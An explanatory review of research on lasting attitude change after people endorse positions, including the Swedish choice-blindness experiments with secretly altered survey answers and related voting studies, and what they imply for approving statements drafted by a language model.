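# Lasting attitude change after people endorse or defend positions they did not choose

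## How endorsing a position could change what a person thinks

People who sign, accept or argue for a position they did not choose sometimes favour it more strongly afterwards. Social psychologists have studied this effect since the 1950s, usually by getting students to say or write something they did not believe and then asking their opinion of it. The effect also matters for a newer practice, in which a language model (a program that generates text) writes a statement on behalf of a group and the organisers ask the members to approve it.

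Suppose a city consults its residents about closing the high street to cars. One resident writes that she would like less traffic but worries about the shops. On a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), she gives the closure a 4. A model uses her answer and several others to draft a statement in favour of closing the street at weekends. She reads it, finds it reasonable and signs. A month later the organisers ask her the original question again, and she answers 6.

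Her rating measures her attitude, or how far she favours or opposes something. Her signature is an endorsement, an act that marks a position as one's own. Confirming a position, voting for it or accepting it in public are also endorsements. Ratification is the step at which organisers ask participants to endorse a drafted text as a fair statement of their group's view, so a resident who hates the plan could honestly ratify a statement that most of the group likes it.

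### Reporting agreement and creating it

The resident may have already held the view she signed, but signing may also have created some of her agreement. She may have favoured a weekend closure all along and had no way to show it on a scale that asked about closure in general. In that case, the model's text expressed her existing view, and she signed it because she agreed. Signing created some of the agreement if she would have kept answering 4 after reading the same text without signing it.

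Both can happen in one person, and an approval rate cannot separate them. If 80 of 100 residents sign, the organisers learn only that 80 were willing to sign at that moment, not how many would have agreed the day before or how many would still agree if nobody had asked for a signature.

Reading the text can also change a person's mind before they sign it. The draft may contain a good argument, and readers learn from it what their neighbours think, which can itself be persuasive. Cooper (2019), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, recalls the psychologist Leon Festinger's early proposal that people have a basic drive to hold correct opinions, so when they find that their attitudes differ from others', they try to influence those people or give way to them. A shift from 4 to 6 could therefore come from the text, the group, that month's news, or the fact that people rarely give the same rating twice,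 and only the further change caused by signing is an effect of endorsement.

### Five explanations

The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts, which Festinger made into a theory in 1957. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, set out the reasoning. A person believes X and has publicly said "not X". Those two pieces of knowledge clash. Any reason she had for saying it, such as a payment or a threat, fits with having said it and takes some of the edge off. If D is the sum of everything that clashes and C the sum of everything that fits, the total dissonance depends on

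D / (D + C).

With invented numbers, let D be 4. A weak reason worth 1 gives 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, while a strong reason worth 12 gives 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. She cannot take back what she said, but she can change her opinion to match it. Oddly, this implies that more pressure should produce less change, and that opinions should change most when the pressure was barely enough to get her to make the statement.

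To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had students at Stanford spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. They then offered some of them one dollar, and others twenty, to tell the next student, who was actually an undergraduate hired for the part, that the tasks had been fun. A control group skipped this step. Afterwards an interviewer, who did not know which group each student was in and seemed to belong to a separate project, asked them to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been from -5 to +5. The control group averaged -0.45, the twenty-dollar group -0.05 and the one-dollar group +1.35. The groups hardly differed when asked how much they had learned, a question the researchers had included because a higher rating on it would not ease the discomfort.

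Nobody paid the resident and she was free to refuse, so she has few outside reasons to explain why she endorsed the text. But she found it reasonable, so she may have little to feel uncomfortable about.

The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that the discomfort was not needed to explain the change in attitude. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, by noticing what they did and asking what attitude would explain it. Bem played volunteers a recording of a man praising a dull peg-turning task. Volunteers who believed the man had been paid one dollar thought he had enjoyed the task more than those who believed he had been paid twenty. This was the pattern Festinger and Carlsmith had found, even though the listeners had no access to the man's feelings. The resident might similarly reason that she signed without being forced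 to, so she is probably in favour. This effect should be strongest in people whose opinions were vague to begin with.

The dissonance and self-perception accounts are hard to tell apart, since both predict more change after a freely chosen act. In *Dissonance and self-perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) proposed that dissonance applies when people endorse a position they would normally reject, and self-perception when they endorse one they find acceptable. They had people commit themselves to endorsing a position and gave some of them an outside stimulus on which they could blame any unease. If unease drives the change, people who blame it on something else have no need to change. When the position was one they would normally reject, these participants moved no more than people who had been given little choice. When the position was acceptable to them, they moved anyway. Ronis and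 Greenwald questioned this division, and Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1979) replied in *On the relationship of data to theory* that neither theory alone could explain the existing data. If the division holds, self-perception looks like the better guide to consultations, because people who find a draft objectionable will mostly decline to sign it. This inference is weaker where people feel pressed to go along with the group.

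In self-persuasion, someone who has to argue for a position thinks up reasons for it, and those reasons convince her. Festinger and Carlsmith describe two studies by Janis and King in which people improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with. Their opinions changed more than those of people who only heard the speech or who read a prepared one aloud. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, collected several possible explanations. A person preparing a case may look for points that support it and remember them better than other points. She may accept arguments more readily because she thinks of them as her own. She may also choose more convincing arguments because she knows better than a stranger what persuades her. The effect seems to have limits. In the experiment reported in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, improvising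 arguments changed attitudes more than passive exposure did, but only on the more important issue.

This could explain the one-dollar result if the students paid a dollar had argued harder. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know what each student was paid scored them on five dimensions, including how convincing the student was and how much he said in favor of the tasks. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on all five. So greater effort probably doesn't explain why the lie had more effect on the students paid a dollar.

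In Greenwald's main experiment, opinions shifted before anyone had written an essay. He told fifty students that they would write in support of either a general or a specialised college education, and he assigned the sides arbitrarily. Before writing, they judged whether each of ten short arguments was valid. Students who expected to defend their own view judged in a partisan way, with supporters of general and specialised education scoring 7.95 points apart on an index from -10 to +10. Among students who expected to argue against their own view, the gap was 1.70. Greenwald then asked for their opinions without having them write the essays, and found that they had shifted towards the assigned side. He concluded that much of the effect of arguing the other side may come from giving it a fair hearing. The students had to write down a reason for each judgement, so they had given the arguments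 some thought. On this account, someone who only signs a statement should change her opinion very little unless she works out why she is signing, because she has no case to prepare.

A fourth possibility is that her memory changes. A month later, the resident may have forgotten the 4 and her worry about the shops. She may remember only the text she signed and take it for what she thought all along. In self-perception, by contrast, she might remember her old answer and still conclude from her signature that she now feels differently. The memory explanation doesn't require discomfort or new arguments, only confusion about where an opinion came from. Researchers can cause this confusion deliberately by secretly altering people's survey answers and returning them as the originals. A draft that borrows a participant's own phrases might lead to the same mistake without any deception, although this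 too is an inference. Asking her what she answered the first time would be a simple check.

The last explanation is that the person's attitude does not change at all and they only want to look consistent. Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*, describe the typical experiment as a predicament. A student has just freely misled somebody. He can't say that he was forced, because the experimenter explicitly told him he could refuse. But he can report that he never disagreed much, which would mean he did nothing wrong. A student who had no real choice already has an excuse and doesn't need to report a new opinion. Consistent with this explanation, participants reported more change when they thought their audience had seen what they did.

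Schlenker and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why some experiments had found more change after larger payments, the reverse of what dissonance theory predicts. They argued that a large payment can look like a bribe. A student who takes the money and then says he firmly opposes the position he endorsed has admitted to being bought, and he can avoid that admission by stating a milder opinion. Three experiments supported this explanation. Larger payments produced more change when the setting brought bribery to mind and less when it did not.

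The milder answer only works as a defence if nobody knows what the student thought beforehand, and Schlenker and colleagues point out that participants in these experiments usually assumed nobody did. The city, however, has the resident's first answer, a 4, on file. If she remembers that, she can't look consistent with her signature without looking inconsistent with her first answer, and it isn't obvious which inconsistency would bother her more. This account doesn't require her to be lying, since Schlenker and colleagues count unconscious attempts to manage an impression as well as deliberate ones.

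### What each account predicts

The accounts differ on points that an experiment can test. Some entries below, especially those on authorship and duration, are inferences from the logic of each account. The early experiments did not use texts that someone else had drafted from a participant's own opinions.

| Account | Is endorsement without argument enough? | Does free choice matter? | Does knowing that someone else wrote the text matter? | Should the change last? |
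|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Yes, if the text conflicts with the person's view | Yes, a great deal | Somewhat: "I only signed it" is a partial excuse | Probably, since going back would revive the conflict |
| Self-perception | Yes | Yes: an act under pressure reveals little | Somewhat: a signature reveals less than one's own words | As long as the act comes to mind and later behaviour fits it |
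| Self-persuasion | No, or only weakly | Not much | Yes: people accept their own arguments more readily | Yes, as long as the person remembers the arguments |
| Altered memory | Yes | No | Yes: a clear label should prevent the mix-up | Until something reminds the person of the first answer |
| Wish to look consistent | Yes | Yes: without choice there is nothing to justify | Somewhat, again as an excuse | No: it should vanish in an anonymous survey with no link to the signing |

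No single result can show which explanation is right. If the resident still answers 6 in an anonymous survey run by strangers, the wish to look consistent is an unlikely explanation, but the other four remain possible. Telling participants plainly that a model wrote the draft is more informative, because it should almost entirely prevent altered memory but leave self-perception mostly unaffected.

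### Three terms for reading the results

Researchers usually report the size of a change as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. Suppose residents who signed average 6.0, residents who only read the text average 5.6, and the standard deviation is 2. Then d is 0.4/2, or 0.2, which is small by convention, and the two groups would overlap almost completely. In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, d for the gap between the one-dollar and control groups is roughly 0.8, which is large, but each group had only twenty people, so the true figure could easily be much lower. For Greenwald's fifty students, d is about 0.6 after adjusting for their initial opinions.

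Persistence is the share of an immediate change that remains at a later measurement. If signing raises ratings by 1.0 point on the day and the difference is 0.4 a month later, persistence is 40 per cent. Both measurements need a comparison group, because otherwise a general shift in opinion about the high street could be mistaken for a lasting effect of signing. Festinger and Carlsmith interviewed their students within minutes and Greenwald measured opinions in the same session, so neither experiment measured persistence. Greenwald cites two studies from the late 1960s in which arguing a position produced longer-lasting change than passively receiving a message.

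A comparison as randomised includes everyone the researchers assigned to each condition, even those who noticed the trick, refused or did not comply. Suppose the city picks 100 residents at random to read the statement and sign it, and another 100 only to read it. Of those asked to sign, 70 do so and later average 7, while the 30 who refuse average 3. The readers average 5.8, so signing seems to add 1.2 points if only the signers are compared with them. But all 100 people asked to sign also average 5.8, so the request changed nothing on average. The signers averaged higher because they were the people who already agreed.

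Festinger and Carlsmith noticed that in an earlier study by Kelman, larger rewards persuaded more people to comply, so the group that complied for a small reward differed from the group that complied for a large one. Their own experiment has a milder form of this problem. They discarded 11 of their 71 students, for reasons such as suspicion, refusing the money or telling the waiting student that the tasks were really boring. Seven of the 11 came from the one-dollar group, four from the twenty-dollar group and none from the control group. If those seven had rated the tasks as the control group did, including them would lower the one-dollar average from 1.35 to about 0.9.

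## Survey answers secretly reversed: the Swedish experiments

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden got people to endorse political positions they had rejected minutes earlier, without paying them or asking them to write an essay. They secretly altered people's survey answers and presented the altered versions as the originals. In the street-closure example, the city would return the resident's 4 as a 7 and ask her to confirm it. Psychologists call the altered answer false feedback. Someone who doesn't notice the change and treats the answer as her own shows choice blindness. If the resident then sincerely explains why she supports the closure, she is confabulating, because she is giving reasons for an answer she never gave.

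*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on whether such answers last. The first had 140 participants, and the second repeated the procedure with 232 participants and a few extra measures. An earlier conference paper, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* (Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues, 2016), describes the first experiment and includes some details that the later article leaves out.

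### The procedure

Each participant sat alone with a tablet and read 12 policy statements. They responded to each by drawing a cross on a line from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100. They marked their certainty on a second line.

The experimenter then came back and said that the tablet would pick four of the statements at random for them to go over together, but it showed everyone the same four. These were proposals to raise the petrol tax for city dwellers, subsidise energy-efficient appliances, give schoolchildren free homework help, and move responsibility for schools from local councils to the state. The software had chosen two of the four at random and moved the participant's cross to the other side of the midline, between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. The researchers used these ranges so that the cross would look like a fairly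 clear opinion.

Half the participants read each statement aloud and said where their cross was and what it meant, for example that they agreed to some extent. The other half did the same and also explained why they held that view. The experimenter asked for their reasons but otherwise did not intervene. Anyone could press a button and draw a new cross, and the experimenter told people this if they hesitated or seemed to think something was wrong.

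A few minutes later everyone filled in a paper survey that included the same four statements. The researchers said they wanted to compare paper surveys with electronic ones. Participants came back about a week later for a third survey, and the researchers revealed the trick only after that. Telling people their real answers on the first day would have removed the false belief whose effects the researchers wanted to measure. In the group's earlier political experiments, the researchers had revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they could not tell whether the new opinions would have lasted.

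The experiments randomized which answers the software altered and which participants had to explain themselves, but whether an altered answer was accepted depended on the participants. This makes a large difference to how the results should be read.

### Who accepted the altered answers

Participants accepted 51.6 per cent of the 277 altered answers in the first experiment and 49.6 per cent of the 464 in the second. Around 30 per cent of people accepted both of their altered answers, about as many corrected both, and the rest corrected one.

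People's explanations for altered answers could be quite persuasive. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) quotes a woman from a later experiment who had marked 93 for bringing back a tax on the rich and was shown 15 as her answer. She explained that people who earn more have often studied and invested a lot to get there, and shouldn't be punished for it. A man who had marked 85 for legalising free downloads was shown 10. He admitted that he downloaded things all the time, so it was perhaps strange of him to be against it, but he said he felt bad about reducing other people's income and ended by saying he felt very split.

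People were more likely to accept alterations to opinions they held less firmly. In the first experiment, their average certainty was 56 out of 100 for the altered answers they accepted and 70 for the ones they corrected. In the second, the averages were 58 and 77. People were also more likely to correct alterations to answers near the ends of the scale. Those who described themselves as politically involved corrected no more alterations than anyone else, but those who did well on a short test of reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers did correct more.

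People who corrected a reversed answer usually hadn't spotted the trick. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a similar survey with 118 people and recorded what they said when they corrected an answer. In about 37 per cent of cases they thought they had misread the question or the scale, in 34 per cent they blamed the equipment, and in 29 per cent they said they had changed their minds. Only a few suspected tampering. So these people were comparing the displayed answer with their current view, and most of them assumed the answer was their own.

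### How far the accepted answers moved

The simplest measure is the share of answers that ended up on the other side of the midline from where they began.

| Share on the other side of the midline | Accepted alterations | Corrected alterations | Unaltered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| Experiment 1, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
| Experiment 2, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 13% |
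| Experiment 2, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

A week later, somewhat under half of the reversed answers that participants had accepted were still on the side opposite their original answers. Some of these would have changed sides anyway, as 12 and 17 per cent of the unaltered answers did.

Strandberg and colleagues combined both experiments in a regression to estimate how many points the answers moved. A regression is a statistical model that, here, starts from a base case and adds an adjustment for each way another case differs from it. The base case was an altered answer that the participant had only read out and then corrected, measured minutes later. Such answers moved 3.0 points towards the false answer. The table adds up the adjustments for accepted answers. Positive numbers mean movement towards the false answer.

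| Adjustment, in points out of 100 | Read out, minutes later | Read out, a week later | Explained, minutes later | Explained, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Person accepted the answer | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Person was in the explaining group | | | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Extra if accepted and explained | | | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| A week has passed | | −1.5 | | −1.5 |
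| Extra fading if accepted | | −7.6 | | −7.6 |
| Extra fading if explained | | | | −0.7 |
| Extra fading if accepted and explained | | | | −0.3 |
| **Total movement** | **19.6** | **10.5** | **30.3** | **20.2** |

When people accepted an altered answer and only read it out, their attitudes shifted about 20 points from their original answers, and the shift was about 10 points a week later. When they also explained the altered answer, the shift was about 30 points at first and about 20 after a week. Strandberg's thesis correctly gives 16.6 points as the effect of accepting an answer and 9.8 as the extra effect of confabulating, but these figures are single rows of the table, so they measure differences from other groups of altered answers rather than the total shift from people's original answers.

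Both groups lost a similar number of points over the week, 9 in one and 10 in the other. Persistence was 54 per cent for the answers people read out and 67 per cent for those they explained, but the model is too imprecise to show that explained answers faded more slowly.

A shift of 20 points would usually bring someone close to undecided rather than to the opposite view, because original answers were on average 23 points from the midline in the first experiment and 26 in the second. The researchers wrote in Scientific American that people who had favoured higher taxes were more likely afterwards to be undecided or even opposed.

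### What happened across all altered answers

The figures of 10 and 20 points leave out every answer that a participant corrected. Comparing all the answers randomly assigned to be altered with all those left unaltered gives much smaller effects.

In the first experiment, participants' answers initially shifted 12.8 points more when they had been altered than when they had been left alone. A week later, the difference was 4.6 points, or 36 per cent of the original effect. In the second experiment, the difference fell from 12.1 points to 7.3, or 60 per cent of the original effect. The margins of error are wide enough that the true rate of persistence could be the same in both experiments.

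The share of answers that crossed the midline shrinks in the same way. In the first experiment, 41 per cent of the accepted answers and 10 per cent of the corrected ones were on the other side after a week. People accepted about half of the altered answers, so roughly 26 per cent of all altered answers were on the other side, against 12 per cent of unaltered ones. In the second experiment, the figures were about 27 and 17 per cent. So for every hundred answers the software altered, about 10 to 14 more were on the other side a week later than if it had altered none.

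Most of the gap between the two sets of results comes from simple averaging. Minutes after the alteration in the first experiment, accepted answers had moved 24.1 points, corrected ones 2.5 and unaltered ones 1.1. Weighting the accepted and corrected answers by their shares gives

0.516 × 24.1 + 0.484 × 2.5 = 13.6 points.

Subtracting the 1.1 points that unaltered answers moved leaves 12.5, close to the 12.8 the researchers estimated.

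The rest of the gap is harder to deal with because the accepted answers were different from the start. People had been less sure of them, and loosely held opinions may drift over a week anyway. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) lists sorting participants by something that happened after the treatment as a common mistake in experimental research.

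The first experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. A week later, corrected answers had moved an average of only 0.3 points, away from the false answer, while unaltered answers had drifted an average of 2.3 points towards the midline. About half of those unaltered answers must have been ones that people would have corrected if the software had altered them. If that half did not move, the other half must have drifted nearly 5 points. In that case, accepted answers, which had moved 13 points after a week, would have moved about 5 points without the trick, and accepting the false answer caused the other 8 or so.

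A more standard way to estimate the effect for accepted answers is to divide the effect across all altered answers by the share that people accepted. This gives about 9 points for the first experiment (4.6 divided by 0.516) and about 15 for the second (7.3 divided by 0.496). Both estimates assume that false feedback had no effect on people who corrected it, which may not be quite true.

Another option is to split the answers by how certain people were beforehand, since nothing that happened later could change that. Strandberg and colleagues did this in the first experiment, and certainty made little difference to how far altered answers moved. This is odd, because people corrected the answers they were sure of far more often. One possible reason is that confident people tend to start further from the midline, so those who accept an alteration have further to move. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues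 (2025) point out a drawback of this method in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, which is that asking people about a trait before an experiment can change how they respond to the experiment. Someone who has just marked herself as very certain may read her answer more carefully when it comes back.

Excluded participants are a smaller worry. The researchers excluded 10 of 150 people from the first experiment and 32 of 264 from the second because of missed sessions or equipment failures. Everyone had both altered and unaltered answers, so excluding someone removed some of both.

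Strandberg and colleagues compare their results with a door-to-door canvassing experiment by Broockman and Kalla, who moved attitudes towards transgender people by around 10 points out of 100 with a much more involved conversation. Briefly altering people's answers seems to shift attitudes as much or more if one counts only the altered answers they accepted. Across all altered answers, the lasting effect was 5 to 7 points. That is still large for a single intervention that took a few minutes, and the second experiment reproduced it with a larger group.

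### Whether giving reasons made the difference

The title of the 2018 article attributes lasting change partly to confabulation. The evidence from accepted answers seems to support this. People who explained a false answer moved about 10 points further than those who only read it out, and the difference was statistically significant in both experiments (p = .0039 and p = .029). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below .05.

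But across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift, and the difference was not significant in either experiment (p = .23 and p = .085). Both estimates favored explaining, and they are compatible with no effect but also with an extra shift of 9 or 10 points.

The results differ because people who had to give reasons also corrected more. They corrected 53.3 per cent of alterations in the first experiment and 55.6 per cent in the second, compared with 43.6 and 45.7 per cent among people who only read the altered answers out. Regressions that controlled for certainty and the strength of the original answer did not show a significant effect of explaining on corrections, but the gap was about ten percentage points both times. Some people may have looked for reasons, found none and realised that they disagreed.

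Suppose the software alters 100 answers in each group. Using rounded figures for the survey given minutes later, people in the reading group accept 55 answers, which move 20 points each, and correct 45, which move 3 points each, for an average of 12.4 points. People in the explaining group accept 45 answers, which move 30 points each, and correct 55, which move 4 points each, for an average of 15.7. Accepted answers move 10 points more in the explaining group, but the group's overall average is only about 3 points higher because people accept fewer of the altered answers.

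This also makes the 10-point difference harder to interpret. If having to explain leads people to correct the answers they feel most strongly about, the answers they leave uncorrected will be the easiest to shift. The explaining group would then seem to move further even if giving reasons changed nobody's mind.

In the example, accepted answers moved a total of 1,100 points in the reading group (55 × 20) and 1,350 in the explaining group (45 × 30). If explaining only filtered out ten answers, the ten extra answers accepted in the reading group would have to account for the 250-point difference by moving an average of 25 points in the opposite direction, even though people had accepted them. That is hard to believe, so giving reasons probably had some effect of its own.

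Still, the estimate of 9.8 extra points is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.4 to 16.1. If the true figure were near the bottom of that range, filtering could explain all of it, as long as the ten missing answers were ones that barely moved.

The conference paper is another reason for caution, because its results suggest that explaining an opinion can unsettle it slightly even when the opinion is one's own. Sivén and colleagues measured how far answers moved in either direction. In the first follow-up, people who gave reasons moved 3.7 points further than people who did not, whether or not the software had altered their answers. The 2018 article counted direction, so movements up and down cancelled out and the difference between the two groups disappeared.

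By the same measure, even ratings on items that had not been altered differed from the original by an average of 7.5 points within minutes and about 10 points after a week. The average rating looks stable mainly because increases and decreases cancelled each other out.

### Longer explanations did not produce larger shifts

If people talk themselves into a position by coming up with arguments, those who talk longer should change their attitudes more. Strandberg and colleagues tested this in the second experiment by timing the explanations, which lasted from 36 seconds to just over four minutes and averaged a minute and a half.

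For accepted answers, an extra 39 seconds of talking (one standard deviation) went with an extra shift of 0.2 points, which is practically nothing. But the margin of error was nearly 6 points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Talking time is also a crude measure, since it doesn't show how many points someone made or how good they were.

For corrected answers, however, an extra 39 seconds went with a shift of 4.4 points towards the false answer, and this shift did not fade over the week. From informal observation, Strandberg and colleagues think that some people began to justify the false answer before rejecting it, and that even this unfinished justification affected their attitudes. That may be right, but the researchers did not assign people to take longer, and those who took longest may have had the weakest opinions to begin with. The time also included finding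 the button and drawing a new cross.

Strandberg concludes in his thesis that committing to a position out loud probably matters more than how many arguments a person produces. The timing results fit this, but the comparison between the groups can't confirm it. Both groups told the experimenter where they stood, so if saying it aloud were enough, they should have moved about equally. The explaining group also defended the position. Doing so may have made the position feel more like their own, or it may have felt like a stronger promise to the person listening.

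### Which explanation fits

Of the accounts set out earlier, altered memory fits the first follow-up very well. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people who accepted a false answer had two records of their opinion to reconcile, the faint trace of what they first marked and the clear picture of what the tablet showed them. If they gave each equal weight, they should land halfway between. In the first experiment, original answers averaged 23 points on one side of the midline and the false ones about 25 on the other, a distance of 48 points. Half of that is 24, and accepted answers moved 24.1. (The match is a little flattering, since accepted answers probably started closer to the middle than the average answer did.)

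If this is what happened, the survey taken minutes later may have measured people's memory of their supposed answer more than their attitude towards the petrol tax. The survey a week later is more convincing, because people had spent the week with their usual friends and news and were less likely to remember exactly where the cross had been. But nobody asked them what they thought they had answered the first time, so the experiments can't show whether they had changed their opinion or misremembered their old one.

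The researchers favor the self-perception explanation, in which people treated the displayed answer as evidence of what they thought. They consider this reasonable, since a form that someone filled in ten minutes ago is normally a good guide to her opinions. They also argue that their method improves on older experiments in which people knew that the position was not theirs. Self-perception and altered memory both require people to believe the false answer was their own, and these experiments don't show whether anything beyond that belief contributed to the attitude change.

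Cognitive dissonance is a less well-supported explanation. It should apply here under the division that Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed, because the false answers were on the side of the scale that people had rejected. But dissonance requires a person to sense a conflict, and someone who believes the false answer is her own has no conflict to resolve. Strandberg reports that discomfort did not come up in hundreds of interviews. In the 2019 study, people who said they valued consistency were no more likely than others to correct their answers. Neither finding is strong evidence, because nobody measured discomfort directly and a study of 118 people could easily miss a modest link.

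Self-persuasion can't fully explain the attitude change. People who only read out a false answer, and were never asked for arguments, still shifted about 20 points if they accepted it, and about 10 points of that shift remained a week later. The experiments also can't rule out that participants wanted to look consistent. They had told an experimenter where they stood, and the same team collected the later surveys. Someone who remembered saying that she opposed the school reform might have answered the later survey to match.

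The Swedish participants differ from the resident who signs a statement mainly in having a false belief about their own answers. The resident knows that a model drafted the text, and nobody has told her that she gave a 7 when she gave a 4. Any part of the Swedish shift that came from altered memory should therefore mostly not carry over to her.

### Students, four policies and one week

The participants were mostly in their early twenties, recruited on campus and paid in cinema vouchers. In the second experiment, their politics were on average well to the left of centre. Young people at a university may have fewer settled opinions than the adults who attend a local consultation, or they may be more practised at arguing for any position they are given. Strandberg and colleagues say the study needs repeating with a representative sample.

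The topics were real issues in Swedish politics at the time, which makes the result more impressive than if people had been rating holiday destinations. But they were also quite specific, and someone can care a great deal about climate change without having a firm view on subsidised fridges. Since people held on to the answers they were sure of, they might well accept fewer reversed answers in a survey about abortion or immigration, and the overall effect would then be smaller. All the estimates come from the same four statements, so they are weak evidence about political attitudes in general.

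The experiments also don't show what happens after a week. By then, accepted answers had lost between a third and a half of their initial shift, and two follow-ups are too few to tell whether the remaining shift was still shrinking or had stabilized. The researchers could not have kept following the same people, because they told everyone at the end of the third survey what the tablet had done.

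## Votes, memories, faces and holidays: where the shift lasts and where it fades

Other experiments have given people false feedback about issues they care about more than those in the Swedish policy survey, including how they will vote, and about judgements unrelated to politics. People accepted false answers in almost all of these experiments. Few researchers checked for a change days or weeks later, and those who did got mixed results.

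People can fail to notice that their answers have been changed, even on fiercely disputed questions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed 160 people in a park. Some rated general moral principles, and others rated controversies then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight terrorism. A sticky slip on the clipboard then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. People caught 47 per cent of the reversals, including those they mentioned only afterwards, which is close to the rate for the petrol tax and the fridges. When their original rating was at the very end of the scale, they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals. So caring about a subject protects people from this trick less than one might expect. The researchers explained the trick straight away, so nobody knows whether any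 of these people changed their minds.

### Voting intentions in Sweden and Argentina

Shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election, the same group tried to shift people's voting intentions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), participants marked how they meant to vote on a 100-millimetre line between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, then answered 12 questions on which the coalitions disagreed. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original. These participants explained about four of the false answers each and corrected 22 per cent of those. They and the experimenter then counted up which coalition the answers favoured. For 92 per cent of them, the total favoured the other coalition, and all of these people accepted it as their own.

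When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total, compared with 1.7 in a control group of 47 people whose answers were unaltered. The effect was fairly large (d about 0.66). The 15.9 average includes people who corrected some of their answers, so it avoids the sorting problem that affected the accepted answers in the policy survey.

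Hall and colleagues also reported that 48 per cent of people were open to changing coalition, but that figure includes the 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after. About 10 per cent switched sides, 19 per cent went from a clear preference to undecided, and 6 per cent went from undecided to a clear preference.

The false total also gave voters a reason to reconsider. A voter who is told that she agrees with the other coalition on eight issues out of 12 might reasonably doubt her vote, even if her opinion on every issue is unchanged. Such doubt fits self-perception theory, but it doesn't show that she now wants a lower petrol tax, because the researchers didn't ask her about the issues again. They also didn't follow anyone up later.

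The voting effect disappeared in Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the Swedish procedure for the 2015 presidential run-off. Three trained magicians tested 56 people in Buenos Aires in the week before the vote. People corrected 40 per cent of the false answers they had to explain, and the tally then placed them on the side of the candidate they opposed. Nobody who had a preferred candidate switched. If one person in ten had been ready to switch, as in Sweden, the chance of no switches among 50 people would be about half a per cent.

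An online version had 3,106 participants. The software moved two answers just across the midpoint, and people left 55 per cent of these alterations in place. A message then claimed that a complex algorithm had found their views closer to those of the candidate they didn't support. Afterwards, 5 per cent of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, against 3.9 per cent of the control group (p = 0.24). With groups this large, the true difference is unlikely to be much more than 3 percentage points.

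The online trick was weaker than the Swedish one because it altered only two answers, and people had to trust an algorithm instead of watching the total add up. But the face-to-face version was close to the original, so the difference probably has something to do with the voters or the election. The Argentine race was between two men, and the country was bitterly divided over the outgoing president. Participants said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. About half of the Swedes who didn't move gave similar reasons, such as their ideology or how they had always voted. The measures also differed, since the Swedes marked a line that could register a small loss of enthusiasm, while the Argentines had to name their choice.

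Argentine voters were also better at noticing changes to their answers on issues at the centre of the campaign. Government supporters did better on welfare and the distribution of wealth, and opposition supporters did better on corruption.

The online experiment also found signs of doubt in people who left the false answers alone. Participants rated their confidence in each answer after seeing it again. On average, they gave 74.2 out of 100 to altered answers they hadn't corrected and 80.4 to genuine answers at about the same point on the answer scale. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection and propose that a separate mechanism in the brain monitors the explanations people give themselves. There may be a simpler explanation, since someone who strongly supports a policy could find a mildly negative answer slightly wrong without thinking it worth changing. The result weakens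 the argument that people who accept a false answer sense no conflict and so can't experience dissonance, although low confidence is not the same as discomfort.

### American voters and the middle of the scale

For *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues approached people in New York during the week of the first 2016 presidential debate. The 122 participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage, by marking a line with one candidate at each end. For 69 participants chosen at random, the experimenter secretly moved most of the marks closer to the middle, rather than to the opposite side.

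These people corrected only 12 per cent of the false marks they had to explain. One man had placed his mark for experience at 94 per cent of the way to Clinton and was then shown it at 59. He explained that Trump was a successful businessman and Clinton had spent years in office, so both were experienced. The experimenter then told nearly everyone in the group that most of their answers were "open-minded", and 94 per cent gave reasons why. The flattering label probably helped. The researchers wonder what would have happened if they had called people wishy-washy.

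Participants then rated how competent each candidate would be as a leader. The average gap between the two candidates was 53 points in the experimental group and 48 in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So people who had just explained their open-mindedness were no more moderate than the control group when they gave a fresh answer.

In an online experiment with 498 people, participants corrected 41 per cent of the alterations, and over 70 per cent of each candidate's supporters justified their supposed open-mindedness. Participants' overall preference between the candidates again did not differ significantly from the control group's. This second test was less sensitive because it compared average positions on a scale from Trump to Clinton, so if both camps had moved towards the middle, their movements would have partly cancelled out.

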